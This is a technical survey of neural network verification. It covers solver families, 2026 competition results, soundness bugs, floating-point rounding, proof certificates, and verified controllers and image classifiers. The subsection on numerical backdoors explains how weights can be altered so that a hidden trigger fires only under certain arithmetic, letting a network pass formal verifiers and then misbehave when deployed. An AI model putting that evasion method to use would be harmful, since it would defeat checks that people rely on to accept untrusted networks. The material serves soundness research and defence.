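The leading programs are hybrids. α,β-CROWN sometimes uses MILP, and NeuralSAT combines an SMT-style search with bound propagation. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, tuned slopes, MILP and branch and bound. It also describes the possible values of a whole layer using zonotopes, which record how neurons depend on shared sources of uncertainty, and star sets, which apply linear maps to a flat-sided region. No program that relied on MILP alone entered, and neither did Marabou or a dedicated constraint programming solver.

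Solvers in the same family can also differ more than the families do. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN both use branch and bound, but on a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries and PyRAT settled 8. The benchmark's networks have only 275 parameters.

One benchmark comes close to a test of logical search. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a ReLU network. Any large advantage that clause learning gives SMT-style verifiers should appear on this benchmark. NeuralSAT settled all 100 queries, but so did α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright. The formulas may be too small to separate the verifiers.

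Hardware also matters. Ten of the 13 teams chose a machine with a GPU, and the best program without one was SuperSimple. CPU-based MILP and SMT solvers gain little from a GPU. But a GPU is not the only factor, since PyRAT came third in 2025 without one and third again in 2026 with one.

Tuning could account for gaps as large as those between places in the ranking. On the 2024 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled far fewer queries with its default settings than with tuned ones. A user with a new network gets results closer to those from the default settings.

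The competition also gives no credit for a tight margin, and it awards points for some "unsat" answers that it can't confirm. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks, although it works by sampling and its "unsat" answers are not proofs.

### Vibecheck and the cost of building a verifier

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The new entry came within 3% of the winning score and was the best or joint best on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, with no penalties in that track.

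Stony Brook also entered nnenum, a verifier that Bak has been developing since at least 2021, which scored 489.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nnenum runs without a GPU and was entered in about half as many benchmarks. Still, two people with a coding agent built a verifier that outscored almost every program that specialist teams had developed over several years.

Several things made Vibecheck easier to build than a similar tool might be elsewhere. Bak is an expert who has helped organise the competition for years. Other groups had already published most of the methods Vibecheck uses, although its developers think its GPU branch-and-bound solver may be new. The developers could also test it on thousands of queries from the public benchmarks of past competitions. The result is good evidence that implementing known verification methods now takes much less work for people who understand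 them, but weaker evidence about inventing new ones.

Now that solvers are easier to implement, researchers could also fill some of the gaps in the comparison. The constraint programming solver JET has been tested on only nine queries, and the effort of building a mature version is now a less convincing reason not to find out how it compares with the others.

### Controlled comparisons

Bunel and colleagues compared the families under more equal conditions in 2020. Every solver ran on a single processor core and had up to two hours per property, or one hour for the larger MNIST networks. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the solvers were older and none used a GPU.

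| Problems | Inputs | ReLUs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 6 | A few dozen | Most solvers finished within about 10 seconds; SMT and MILP were extremely fast |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | Branch and bound on the inputs won |
| Networks with correlated neurons | 5–25 | Up to about 125 | MILP won |
| Smaller MNIST network | 784 | 1,226 | Branch and bound on the neurons won, except on the hardest properties |
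| Larger MNIST network | 784 | 4,804 | Branch and bound on the neurons won at every level of difficulty |

The two SMT solvers, Reluplex and Planet, were at a disadvantage because they used GLPK, a free linear programming solver, while the others used Gurobi, which is potentially faster. The comparison between MILP and branch and bound on the MNIST networks is better controlled because Bunel and colleagues gave both methods the same neuron bounds.

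They also measured how long each solver spent on a subproblem, using 20 of the ACAS Xu properties:

| Solver | Seconds per subproblem |
|---|---|
| Planet (SMT) | 0.0015 |
| MILP | 0.017 |
| Reluplex (SMT) | 0.30 |
| Branch and bound on the inputs | 1.81 |

The winning method was about 100 times slower per subproblem than MILP, but it won because it recalculated the neuron bounds each time and so needed far fewer subproblems. β-CROWN later succeeded on image networks by using many fast but looser bounds instead. The best balance between tightness and speed therefore depends on the network and the hardware, and earlier rankings may not hold later.

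MILP and other methods based on linear programs fell behind as networks grew because each linear program took longer to solve. On the larger MNIST network, a single one took more than five seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds on the smaller network. Neither method could explore many subproblems in an hour, so the choice of which neurons to split first mattered more.

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), König, Bosman and colleagues tested several CPU and GPU verifiers on robustness queries for 79 networks. They ran the verifiers as a user would, without the tuning that developers do for the competition. They found that no verifier was best on every query, and that a user could settle more queries by running several together than by relying on the best one.

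There was less of this among the leaders in the 2026 competition, where only two benchmarks had a program that settled more queries than α,β-CROWN. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck settled one more. On a set of vision transformers, a verifier called ACT returned 200 "unsat" answers to α,β-CROWN's 123, but no other program confirmed the extra ones. A likely explanation is that the leading programs have become portfolios of methods themselves, and their developers choose the right method for each benchmark in advance. A user with an unfamiliar network still has to choose a method.

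### Choosing a solver

The number of inputs to a network often predicts verification difficulty better than the number of parameters. One 2026 benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled all 32 queries. The CIFAR-100 networks have at most 3.8 million parameters but 3,072 inputs, and the best program settled 160 of 200 queries. The first set is also easier because most of the weights in its networks are zero.

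For any neural network, it makes sense to run an attack and a quick bound calculation first, as SuperSimple does. The table can help in choosing what to try on the queries these leave unresolved.

| Problem | Family to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with up to about six inputs | Branch and bound on the inputs | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2026 |
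| Image classifier with thousands of inputs | Branch and bound on the neurons, with a GPU | α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 CIFAR-100 queries |
| Small network with few unstable or many correlated neurons | MILP | MILP won on the correlated networks of Bunel and colleagues |
| Network with sigmoid or trigonometric functions | Branch and bound with linear bounds for curves | α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 power-grid queries |
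| Property that links several networks | A verifier that supports VNN-LIB 2.0 | α,β-CROWN earned full points on all 200 queries available only in that format |
| Binarized network | SAT with native counting constraints | The solver by Yang and colleagues settled all 960 of their queries |
| Decision-tree ensemble | MILP, or faster bounds on groups of trees | No shared benchmark compares them |

SMT remains a reasonable choice for a property with unusual logical constraints that the standard format can't express.

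Binarized networks are the clearest case where the competition's winner may be the wrong choice. The 2026 traffic-sign benchmark has 45 queries on networks of this kind. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, but no verifier proved any property. No SAT solver with native counting constraints entered, and the networks have up to 1.7 million parameters, so nobody knows whether such a solver would have done better on the other nine.

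The competition is of little help in determining how bad the worst case is. Kim and Luedtke's measurements on binarized networks, described earlier, give some idea of how much extra computation it takes to find the exact optimum. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the GPU verifiers that lead the ranking.

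## When a verdict can be wrong, and proofs that can be checked

The methods described so far are sound on paper, but every verdict comes from a program running on a real computer. A verdict can be wrong for three reasons:

- **Bugs:** the program does not carry out its method correctly.
- **Tolerances:** the solver accepts solutions that break a constraint by a tiny amount, or stops slightly short of the optimum. The false counterexamples in Bunel and colleagues' MILP experiment arose this way.
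- **Deployment:** the proof concerns a function on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results as it computes.

Bugs and tolerances can make a verdict wrong about the network as written. Even if the verdict is right about that network, it may not hold for the deployed one.

Users can check a "sat" verdict by running the network once on the counterexample. An "unsat" verdict comes with no counterexample to run, so they have to trust the verifier, compare its result with other verifiers' results, or ask for a proof.

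### Bugs that hidden counterexamples exposed

Comparing verifiers can expose a wrong "unsat" verdict (a claim that no violation exists) only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "unsat" for every query about a set of vision transformers, and no other entrant could refute any of these answers. The answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

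Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted counterexamples described earlier, to catch such errors. Many verifiers run an attack first, so if a counterexample were easy to find, they would stop before running the code that produces proofs. The benchmark also includes ordinary queries, so developers can't assume every property is false.

With a limit of 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of up to 10 of the 206 properties known to be false. All ten involved networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both verifiers use the library auto_LiRPA, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the properties held. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. In these networks the window moved by a different distance, so the bounds were wrong,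 and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on vision transformers and a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspected that the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver was at fault, but nobody has established the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supports the vision transformers. The absence of false proofs is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that times out cannot give one.

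### Tolerances and wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Even counterexamples need a rule for borderline cases. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that went slightly past the specified limits. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, y = −|x1 + x2| and both inputs lie between −2 and 2, so the property y > −4.0001 always holds. But if the rules allow inputs up to 2.0001, the point (2.0001, 2.0001) gives y = −4.0002. One verifier could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

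In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU and sorted the results as follows:

| Output in the reference run | Points | Can it show that another verifier's "unsat" is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | Full | Yes |
| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full | No |

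The rule makes the check repeatable, but the reference run also has rounding error, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could fail on another machine.

The organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Agate, an unfinished entry, had 955. The other five verifiers had none. The count includes both false proofs and "sat" answers without a valid counterexample. It misses any false "unsat" that no other entrant refuted.

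The scoring doesn't fully discourage guessing. With the points and penalty described earlier, guessing "unsat" raises the expected score if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. This threshold is lower if some wrong guesses go undetected.

### How rounding changes a verdict

Floating-point arithmetic stores each number with a fixed number of significant digits. Imagine a computer that keeps three decimal digits and rounds after every addition. A network's output is the sum of 100, 0.4, −100 and −0.2, and the property requires it to be positive. The exact sum is 0.2, so the property holds, but the computed sum depends on the order:

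| Order of addition | Running total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100, −100, 0.4, −0.2 | 100, 0, 0.4, 0.2 | Holds |
| 100, 0.4, −100, −0.2 | 100, 100, 0, −0.2 | Fails |

In the second row, 100.4 rounds to 100 and the 0.4 disappears. Real computers keep more digits, but they can lose small amounts in the same way. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes together.

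#### Ordinary networks with carefully chosen images

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) looks for images that a deployed network misclassifies even though MIPVerify has certified the region around them as safe. Jia and Rinard started from an image with a robustness proof and darkened it until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then found the input in the allowed region that came closest to changing the label, and randomly changed its pixels by up to about 0.0000002 each until the deployed network misclassified it.

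Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. With the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, they succeeded in 32 of 64. They had moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these are not failure rates for ordinary images.

CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left some room for numerical error. Loose bounds are not a reliable defence, however, because Jia and Rinard also designed a network that fooled CROWN.

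#### Networks with numerical backdoors

According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the verifier's MILP solver and developed a way to insert a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's behaviour. In later tests, MIPVerify and two other optimization-based verifiers missed the backdoor, while β-CROWN in 64-bit arithmetic detected it.

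The 2025 study used the same insertion method to make backdoors that activate depending on which computer runs the network. One detector neuron adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53, which should give 512. But if the computer adds 2^53 first, each later 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which triggers the backdoor and changes the network's labels.

The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, and none reliably detected this backdoor. The backdoor stays off in exact arithmetic, so a proof of robustness can hold for the real-number function but not for a deployed copy. None of the eight environments in the study triggered this backdoor, but some triggered other backdoors. One network classified 98% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, scored 0.1% when it processed images one at a time and 98% in groups of ten.

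These backdoors require an attacker who can change the network's weights. They matter most when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone it does not trust.

#### Queries with no margin

Wrong verdicts can occur without an attacker if the property has no margin. The queries that Tsao and Talbot used to test JET encode 3SAT formulas. A counterexample must make the network's second output zero or less, but this output is positive whenever any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. Because the network is continuous, the output also cannot be negative when all inputs are 0 or 1. It is therefore exactly zero at every counterexample, so a tiny rounding error can hide one.

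With attacks turned off, α,β-CROWN wrongly returned "unsat" on two of the nine queries on a CPU and on one on a GPU. PyRAT gave two wrong answers on a GPU, where its software library cannot control the direction of rounding. On a CPU, PyRAT rounded its bounds outwards and gave no wrong answers, but it settled only one query in five minutes. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, which is plausible given the lack of any margin, but they did not trace the individual errors.

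### When a margin is large enough

A proved margin can absorb numerical error if we know how large the error can be. Suppose the property requires f(x) > 0 and the deployed network's output differs from f(x) by at most E for every allowed input. Suppose also that the verifier reports a lower bound m on f, which its own rounding may have made too high by at most V. Then:

deployed output ≥ m − V − E

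The property therefore holds for the deployed network if m > V + E. With a margin m of 1 and a total error V + E of at most 0.001, the deployed output is at least 0.999. In the three-digit example, the rounding error of 0.4 exceeded the margin of 0.2.

Even a correct "unsat" verdict shows only that f is positive, so the deployed output could still be negative if f is smaller than E. To rule this out with a feasibility solver, the user can check whether f(x) ≤ V + E is possible, instead of f(x) ≤ 0. With an optimizer's bound, the user doesn't have to choose such a threshold.

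The error estimate has to cover the actual computation. A standard bound for adding n numbers, in any order, is approximately

n × u × (sum of their absolute values)

where u is about 6 × 10^−8 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.1 × 10^−16 in 64-bit arithmetic. If 1,000 numbers have absolute values that add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. For the detector neuron with 512 ones, the bound is about 1,028, which is larger than the exact answer of 512. A verifier that applied this bound would recognise that the neuron could output zero.

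In a deep network, errors from each layer also carry into the next, so the error bound can become much larger than the actual error. The formula does not cover methods such as Winograd, which replace the original sum with a different calculation. A fixed safety threshold cannot replace the error bound, because multiplying the outputs by ten million also multiplies the errors. Jia and Rinard point this out and suggest quantized networks as one solution. If the verifier models the same integer arithmetic as the device, E is zero.

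### What a proof certificate contains

A verifier is usually too complex to prove correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that the verifier produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. Then only the checker needs to be proved correct.

The running example shows what the certificate contains. Here s = x1 + x2, a = max(s, 0), b = max(−s, 0) and y = −a − b, and a counterexample needs y ≤ −5. Suppose the verifier splits on the phase of a, which gives two leaves, the branches where the search ends. If a is active, then b = 0 and a = s. If a is inactive, then a = 0 and b = −s. The equations are:

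1. s − x1 − x2 = 0
2. a − s = 0 when a is active, or b + s = 0 when a is inactive
3. y + a + b = 0

The certificate gives a multiplier for each equation in each leaf:

| Leaf | Multipliers for equations 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of the equations | Highest possible left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| a active, b = 0 | −1, −1, 1 | y + b + x1 + x2 = 0 | −5 + 0 + 2 + 2 = −1 |
| a inactive, a = 0 | 1, −1, 1 | y + a − x1 − x2 = 0 | −5 + 0 + 2 + 2 = −1 |

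The left side must equal zero but is at most −1, so neither leaf contains a counterexample. These numbers are called Farkas multipliers, after a lemma stating that a set of linear constraints has no solution exactly when suitable multipliers exist. A linear programming solver can produce them as it works.

The same multipliers can certify a margin. If we drop the assumption y ≤ −5, the first leaf gives y = −b − x1 − x2 ≥ −4, and the second gives the same bound. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes exact checks for certificates that prove a contradiction and for those that prove a bound.

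*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates for whole search trees. The checker goes through the tree and confirms that:

1. Every split covers both phases of its neuron.
2. Every bound derived from a ReLU follows from an accepted rule. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5.
3. The multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction.

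The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If numerical errors have made them invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

### How much checkable proofs cost

A large search tree has many leaves, and the verifier may derive thousands of bounds while exploring it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that certificates limit scale because they use a lot of memory and require the verifier to turn off any optimizations that its proof system does not support.

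*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortens proofs by deleting derived bounds that they do not need. The program works backwards from each contradiction to find the bounds that led to it, then looks for bounds that it can loosen without losing the contradiction. In the example above, a leaf whose highest value is −1 would still be impossible if looser bounds raised that value to −0.1. The shorter proof would certify a smaller margin, so a user who needs the margin would need to limit how far the program loosens the bounds.

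The following table shows average results for a version of Marabou that produces proofs. A step is one set of multipliers, for either a leaf or a derived bound.

| Benchmark | Steps before | Steps after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s | +11% |
| Neural controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +7% |
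| MNIST classifier | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +24% |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +2% |

Before minimization, checking a proof for the MNIST classifier took longer on average than solving the query. On ACAS Xu, the main problem was memory, and the original version ran out of its 16 gigabytes on 57 of 180 queries. Removing only the unused bounds eliminated these failures. Marabou then settled 151 queries and reached the five-hour limit on the other 29. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled the whole ACAS Xu benchmark within a much shorter time limit, but it ran on a GPU while Marabou used a single processor, so producing certificates explains only part of the gap.

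The checker can also contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker that its developers proved correct using Imandra, a programming language and proof system. According to Isac and colleagues, this checker does not support some basic optimizations, which restricts it to small networks.

The verifier PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An existing program, Carcara, checks them using arithmetic with as many digits as needed. Carcara has not been proved correct, but it is much smaller than PICID and different people developed it. Over 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID returned one unsound result, and its proof marked the steps that could have caused the error. NeuralSAT also produces certificates, which are shorter but less detailed, and its checker uses floating-point arithmetic.

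PICID's certificates do not cover the preprocessing that converts the network and property into equations, so a mistake there could still lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. The proofs also assume real-number arithmetic, so an engineer applying one to a deployed network still needs a certified margin larger than the network's rounding error.

The 2026 competition did not require certificates for "unsat" answers. Ladner and colleagues describe making them compulsory as a long-term goal.

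## What has been certified for controllers and image models

What a proof about a network implies for a drone, a power grid or a camera depends on which property was proved. Ladner and colleagues' 2026 competition included most of the kinds of property that researchers have certified for such systems. The table gives the best result by any single verifier on each benchmark.

| Property | System | Proved | Refuted | Open |
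|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits | Aircraft taxiing controller | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Output limits and monotonicity | Database and video-streaming software | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Output limits, monotonicity and robustness | Wear of aircraft parts | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Monotonicity | ACAS Xu | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Bounded constraint violation | Power grid | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Stability | Simulated quadrotor | 68 | 12 | 0 |
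| Forward invariance | Standard control tasks | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Local robustness | CIFAR-100 images | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Local robustness | TinyImageNet images | 139 | 39 | 22 |

The people who proposed each benchmark chose what to include, and for the two image benchmarks they removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. These figures are therefore not success rates for typical queries.

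### Output limits, monotonicity and power grids

An output limit requires a network's output to stay within a stated range. The taxiing controller uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, and its output must stay within a fixed margin of a simpler linear model's output. If it does, engineers can analyse the linear model instead of the network.

Monotonicity requires an output to rise whenever a particular input rises. The database networks estimate how many records a query will return, and a larger input should produce a larger estimate. The networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last have to satisfy the property only locally, for shifts of 5% to 20% from a particular set of sensor readings.

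The power-grid networks predict how to run a grid for a given demand. A usable prediction must balance the power at every connection point and stay within the limits on lines, generators and voltages. Predictions rarely meet these constraints exactly, so the property allows a small violation. The benchmark includes added layers that calculate the violation using sines, cosines and squares, and the verifier bounds the result.

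A proof shows that no demand close to a known workable case leads to a violation above the tolerance. The researchers chose the tolerances and the range of demand so that a simple attack found no counterexample, which partly explains why so few properties failed. They note that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

### A Lyapunov proof, step by step

A controller reads the state of a system, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. The system is stable if it settles at a target state. To prove stability, researchers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy and is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the target.

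Let the target be x = 0, and let g(x) be the state one step after x with the controller running. Few controllers can recover from every state, so the condition covers only states where V is below some level c:

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 with V(x) < c

If V and g are continuous and the states with V(x) < c form a bounded region, then a system that starts in this region stays there, because V only falls, and converges to the target. The region is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

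A simple system with one state variable illustrates the condition. Without control, x grows by half at each step. The controller pushes back with a force u equal to −x, but the motor limits u to between −0.4 and 0.4:

g(x) = 1.5x + u

With V(x) = |x|, V falls by 0.5|x| when |x| is at most 0.4, because g(x) = 0.5x. When |x| is larger, the motor is at its limit and V falls by 0.4 − 0.5|x|, which is positive only if |x| is below 0.8. The condition therefore holds for c = 0.8 but fails for c = 0.9. At x = 0.85, for example, the next state is 0.875, which is farther from the target.

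To turn the condition into a query, we join the controller, the dynamics and V into one network with two outputs, V(x) and V(g(x)). A counterexample is a state with

c1 < V(x) < c2 and V(g(x)) ≥ V(x)

The lower limit c1 excludes the target, where both outputs are zero and V cannot fall. It also excludes a small area around the target, where the margin is so thin that rounding errors could change the verification result.

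#### What the proof assumes about the dynamics

The proof applies to g, the model of the dynamics, and real systems never match their models exactly. Suppose the real next state can differ from g(x) by up to 0.05. V still falls whenever the model's drop exceeds 0.05, which is true for |x| between 0.1 and 0.7. A system that starts within 0.7 of the target therefore approaches the band where |x| ≤ 0.1. Once inside, it can't leave, because the next state is at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1 from the target. But we can no longer prove that it reaches the target.

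We needed the size of the drop to work this out, and an "unsat" verdict alone does not give it.

The quadrotor benchmark makes a strong assumption by replacing the equations of motion for a drone flying in a vertical plane with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs therefore apply only to the approximation. Extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error over the whole region, and extending them to a real drone would also require limits on wind, sensor error and delay.

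Each query also covers only one ring of states between two levels of V. A proof for one ring doesn't establish stability, because the system could move into the region the ring encloses and then jump back out. To prove stability, the rings together have to cover every level of V from the outer boundary down to a small area around the target.

#### Training controllers that can be verified

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) presents verified controllers that work without observing the full state, for a pendulum and a planar quadrotor. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from sensor readings, and the proof covers both networks together.

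Earlier work with formal guarantees ran an SMT or MILP solver repeatedly during training. The 2024 work used attacks that need little compute during training and ran a strong verifier only at the end. It also dropped the requirement that V fall in states outside the certified region. In the example above, requiring V to fall for every |x| up to 1 would reject the controller, even though it works for every |x| below 0.8.

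*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi and Li, 2024) trains controllers on certified bounds instead of attacks. It starts with the whole region of interest and, during training, splits the parts that are hard to certify into smaller pieces, which the final verification can reuse. The resulting controllers were faster to verify and had larger certified regions of attraction. The networks in the competition's quadrotor benchmark come from this method.

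### Staying safe without settling

Some systems have to stay safe but don't have to settle at a target. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. If every state in the set also satisfies the safety constraint, a system that starts there stays safe indefinitely. In the one-variable example, the states with |x| ≤ 0.7 form such a set. A counterexample to invariance would be a state in the set whose next state is outside it.

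The competition's benchmark for this property uses control tasks with two to six state variables. A trained network marks the safe set, and the verifier checks both conditions over the entire bounded state space. The benchmark includes each network before and after fine-tuning. Six of the 12 queries were true and six were false, which suggests that fine-tuning repaired the sets that had failed.

A control barrier function defines a set of states in which some available action can always keep the system inside the set. In continuous time there is no next state to check, so the proof has to bound how quickly the system approaches the edge of the set. This depends on the function's gradient, so when the function is a neural network, the verifier must bound the network's gradient as well as its output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*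 (2025) extends CROWN-style bounds to gradients for this purpose. The method is faster than exact SMT reasoning but incomplete. According to the paper, verification is the main computational bottleneck, and the computation required depends on the size of the network and the number of state variables.

### Controllers in a closed loop

Researchers can also bound the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states over a fixed period. At each controller update, the verifier computes a set containing every action the network could output, then one containing every state the system could reach before the next update. This requires no Lyapunov or barrier function, but the proof covers only that period.

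*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for such proofs, with four tools and 12 benchmarks containing 23 problems. Together, the tools proved 14, refuted seven and left two open.

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved | Adaptive cruise control, a cart with a rotating weight (3), a unicycle, a single pendulum, a double pendulum, the orientation of a rigid body, a quadrotor, robot navigation (2), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
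| Refuted | An airplane, a second double pendulum, aircraft collision avoidance (5) |
| Open | Spacecraft docking, balancing a pole on a cart |

The cruise control property requires a car to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes suddenly. All four tools proved it, each in under four seconds.

The collision-avoidance problems test whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids the other one, which the original ACAS Xu proofs left open. They use a related system that gives climb and descent advisories. The tools found near collisions in five of the eight cases. The proofs for the other three do not cover everything a pilot might do. The full specification lets the pilot choose from several accelerations at each step, but the tools always used either the middle one or the one that brought the aircraft closest together. Bringing the aircraft closest together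 at each step may not be the worst case over ten steps, because each acceleration also affects later advisories.

The quadrotor has 12 state variables. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there during a five-second flight. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove this only when each starting range was one hundredth as wide.

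Small modelling choices can change the verification result. The single pendulum's controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the pendulum enters the required range on time and stays there for the rest of the run. The fourth tool, immrax, can model only a controller that updates continuously, and the same network fails under that assumption.

The two open problems are hard for different reasons. Sasaki and colleagues say spacecraft docking is hard because of its safety rule, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. The pole's controller updates every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so any looseness in the bounds can build up over 500 steps. CORA proved the pole property with each starting range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original set of starting states.

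None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons. Verifiers can handle much larger networks on their own, but a closed-loop proof has to bound the network's outputs again at every step and track the physical system as well.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

The largest network in VNN-COMP is easier to verify on its benchmark than networks with a small fraction of its parameters:

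| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

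α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the VGG16 properties in under 30 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each, and no other verifier proved all of them. When only a few pixels can change, most neurons probably keep one phase, so the size of the network adds little beyond the cost of each pass. The 18 proofs are also far from a certificate for VGG16 as a whole, since each covers one image and one set of allowed changes.

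The generators draw the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance. Their five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the finished picture, and the property requires this estimate to be close to the requested distance. The benchmark has eight networks of different sizes, and the eight proofs may not include the 68-million-parameter one. A proof shows only that the two networks agree, not that the picture shows a vehicle at that distance.

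Putting an image generator in front of a network can greatly reduce the number of inputs. The taxiing controller takes whole images, but the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. This makes verification much easier, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. It doesn't cover a real camera image with a shadow or reflection that the generator never draws.

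### Image robustness and certified training

Robustness is meant to prevent errors like one Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe, in which changing one pixel of a dashboard-camera image to green makes a network label a red traffic light as green.

Most certified regions are small in physical terms. One competition benchmark covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. The best verifiers proved that 93 of 100 labels stay the same, and found counterexamples for another six. On a simplified object detector, α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of 72 images that at least one predicted box still identifies the right object after any allowed pixel change.

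Most of these results depend on how the network was trained. Ordinary training lowers the error on the training images, while certified training also lowers a bound on the worst error in a region around each image. Interval arithmetic is fast enough to compute this bound at every training step. It gives a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on each wrong label's score, and the loss is calculated from these bounds. Training on this loss tends to produce weights that give tight bounds and keep more neurons stable.

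Using this loss alone makes a network much less accurate. A common compromise mixes it with the loss on attacked images:

loss = (1 − λ) × (loss on an attacked image) + λ × (loss from interval bounds)

A larger λ usually makes the network easier to verify but less accurate.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method of this kind and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and on which the verifier proves it robust.

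| Dataset and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 401 |

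The loss of accuracy is large. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label well over 90% of test images correctly, whereas the networks trained for changes of 8/255 label about 57% correctly, and only about 35% of images have a proof of robustness.

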